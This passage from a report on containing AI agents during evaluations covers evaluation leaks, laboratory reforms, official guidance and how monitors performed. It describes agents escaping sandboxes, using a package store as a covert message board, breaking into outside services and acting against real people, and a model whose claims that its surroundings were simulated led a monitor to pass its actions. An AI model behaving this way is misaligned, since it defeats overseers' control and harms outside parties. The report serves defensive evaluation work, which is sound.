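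Publishing transcripts lets other people find what the evaluator missed. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, then learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without. Scores from the two set-ups were not properly comparable, and the test's documentation was unclear about which one to use.

### The measures applied to the a16z leaks

The table applies these measures to the two leaks in Park and Gleason's test. Its entries on what would have happened are inferences from their account.

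| Measure | Transaction list on Etherscan | Reset of the node |
|---|---|---|
| Keep later data out altogether | Prevents it, if the agent gets the source code as files | Prevents it, because the node has no later block to load |
| Allow-list | Prevents it, if the list covers only source code and contract functions, as in the repaired test | Prevents it, if the list covers requests to the node, as in the repaired test |
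| Keep keys away from the agent | No effect, because the agent had legitimate access | Removes the means for the direct connection, but does not prevent the reset |
| Independent layers | A date limit on responses would back up the allow-list | A filter between node and provider would back up the proxy |
| Test the limits before the run | Very likely to find it | Likely to find it only if the check includes administrative requests |
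| Solvable tasks and a way to stop | Probably little effect | Might have helped, because the agent was struggling with bytecode |
| State the scope in the prompt | Might have prevented it, and would have shown whether the agent broke a rule | The same |
| Read transcripts | Finds it after the run | Finds it after the run |

The two measures that reliably prevent both leaks do so by controlling what information can reach the agent. For a small team, the allow-lists are probably the best place to start, followed by a check before the run and a sentence in the prompt.

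### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI's plan of August 26 assumes that agents may take over any single machine or service. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider cluster of computers. High-risk tasks may not reach the internet directly or through another service, but those that need web content can get cached copies from a controlled service. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop agents from changing their own network boundaries.

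For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tool use. Parts of the plan were unfinished when OpenAI published it, including a tool for halting all evaluations of a given type at once.

Anthropic published its requirements for outside evaluators on August 31, and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. It acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Under the requirements, the sandbox may by default connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service must stay outside the sandbox. (Prime Intellect's experience suggests that evaluators should also switch off any web search the service offers.) A monitor must watch the model's reasoning,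 actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

These requirements don't cover customers who use Anthropic's models with the normal safeguards. Such practices would be voluntary for a team like Park and Gleason's, working with an off-the-shelf product.

AISI will now require its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also building monitors that can flag or block forbidden actions as they happen. In July, its agents acted against real people and organisations for up to three days before a general security system detected unusual traffic. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of that detection.

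The reforms interrupted training and testing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the pause affected some aspects of training. On August 26, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a wider security effort that began in April, before the incidents came to light.

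### Official guidance

CAISI's advice on cheating predates the summer's incidents, and one part of it now looks too permissive for the most capable models. Its policy for hacking tests allows agents to install packages, and OpenAI's agents got out through a service meant for installing them. Anthropic's default is stricter. An evaluator can follow it by installing packages before the run, but then has to guess which ones the agent will need.

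The US government has also drafted broader guidance, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that excludes tests of agents from its scope. It says many of its practices still apply to such tests, but refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft and a protocol from METR, for questions such as sandbox configuration.

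In its 2025 guidance on sandboxes, AISI recommends matching the strength of the isolation to the risk of the test. It supplies software for several levels of isolation, from ordinary containers to virtual machines. After its own incident, AISI added that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### When checking comes too late

A review of past runs can easily miss an incident. For its first search, which covered 141,006 runs, Anthropic relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of transcripts from machines that were also online. That set contained the fourth incident.

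The wider search that followed first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four cases that Anthropic already knew about is a weak test of whether the search would find an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI's staff, by contrast, did get a warning. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. According to OpenAI, the responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. In late May, another team had already noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the outage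 in early July did not know how significant the board was.

More monitoring alone would not have fixed this. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June the responders knew that the activity was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause if somebody had classed the alert as severe. Staff following this rule will also stop some harmless runs.

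People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes treated warnings about training tasks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use longer.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI's researchers had already used what they learned from the attack to improve the monitoring.

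### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic ran its existing monitors on the transcripts of three of its incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run and mainly looks for sabotage, flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed that model's incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

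But hiding the reasoning is not a general solution. In the internal research model's incident, the monitor raised an alarm because the model wrote about the harm it had caused, and the actions and their results alone did not trigger it.

The table also includes the classifier from auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product that checks actions before they run.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
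|---|---|---|---|
| After the run, with the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack | Incident flagged, because the model described the harm |
| After the run, without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | Not reported | No alarm from actions or results |
| Auto mode, before each action | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |

An evaluator could run a monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. Based on these results, this would have caught both the Mythos 5 incident and the research model's incident. It would take more computing time and produce more false alarms.

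After the incidents, Anthropic built monitors that block an action before it runs, and these reliably caught the same behaviour. But Anthropic designed them with these incidents in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle something new. The filters on its public models would also have stopped all three incidents, but they are no use in a hacking test because they block the exercise as soon as they process the instructions.

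### Does isolation make a test unrealistic?

AISI gave its agents internet access because human attackers have it, and a test without it may underestimate what an agent could do. CAISI also accepts that full access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of an agent's ability.

Much of this objection fails for tests built on past events. Block 1,001 did not exist when an attacker was working at block 1,000, so letting an agent read it makes the test less realistic. A sealed sandbox removes that block, but it also removes documentation and other pages that the attacker could have consulted online. An evaluator can restore some of these pages from copies saved before the theft.

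Tests that need the live internet are harder to defend against this objection. Anthropic's answer is to allow access only as an exception, and to work out with the evaluator whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. An evaluator without that ability may have to accept a lower estimate of what the agent can do, and say so when publishing the score.

Isolation causes a different problem for researchers who want to know how an agent would behave when what it does has real consequences. In a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so Anthropic can't be sure how far the results apply to real systems. More detail might make the simulation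 more convincing.

This uncertainty matters less for a test like Park and Gleason's, which measured whether an agent could build a working exploit. Even if their agent knew it was being tested, it would still have to solve the problem, as long as it couldn't access the solution.
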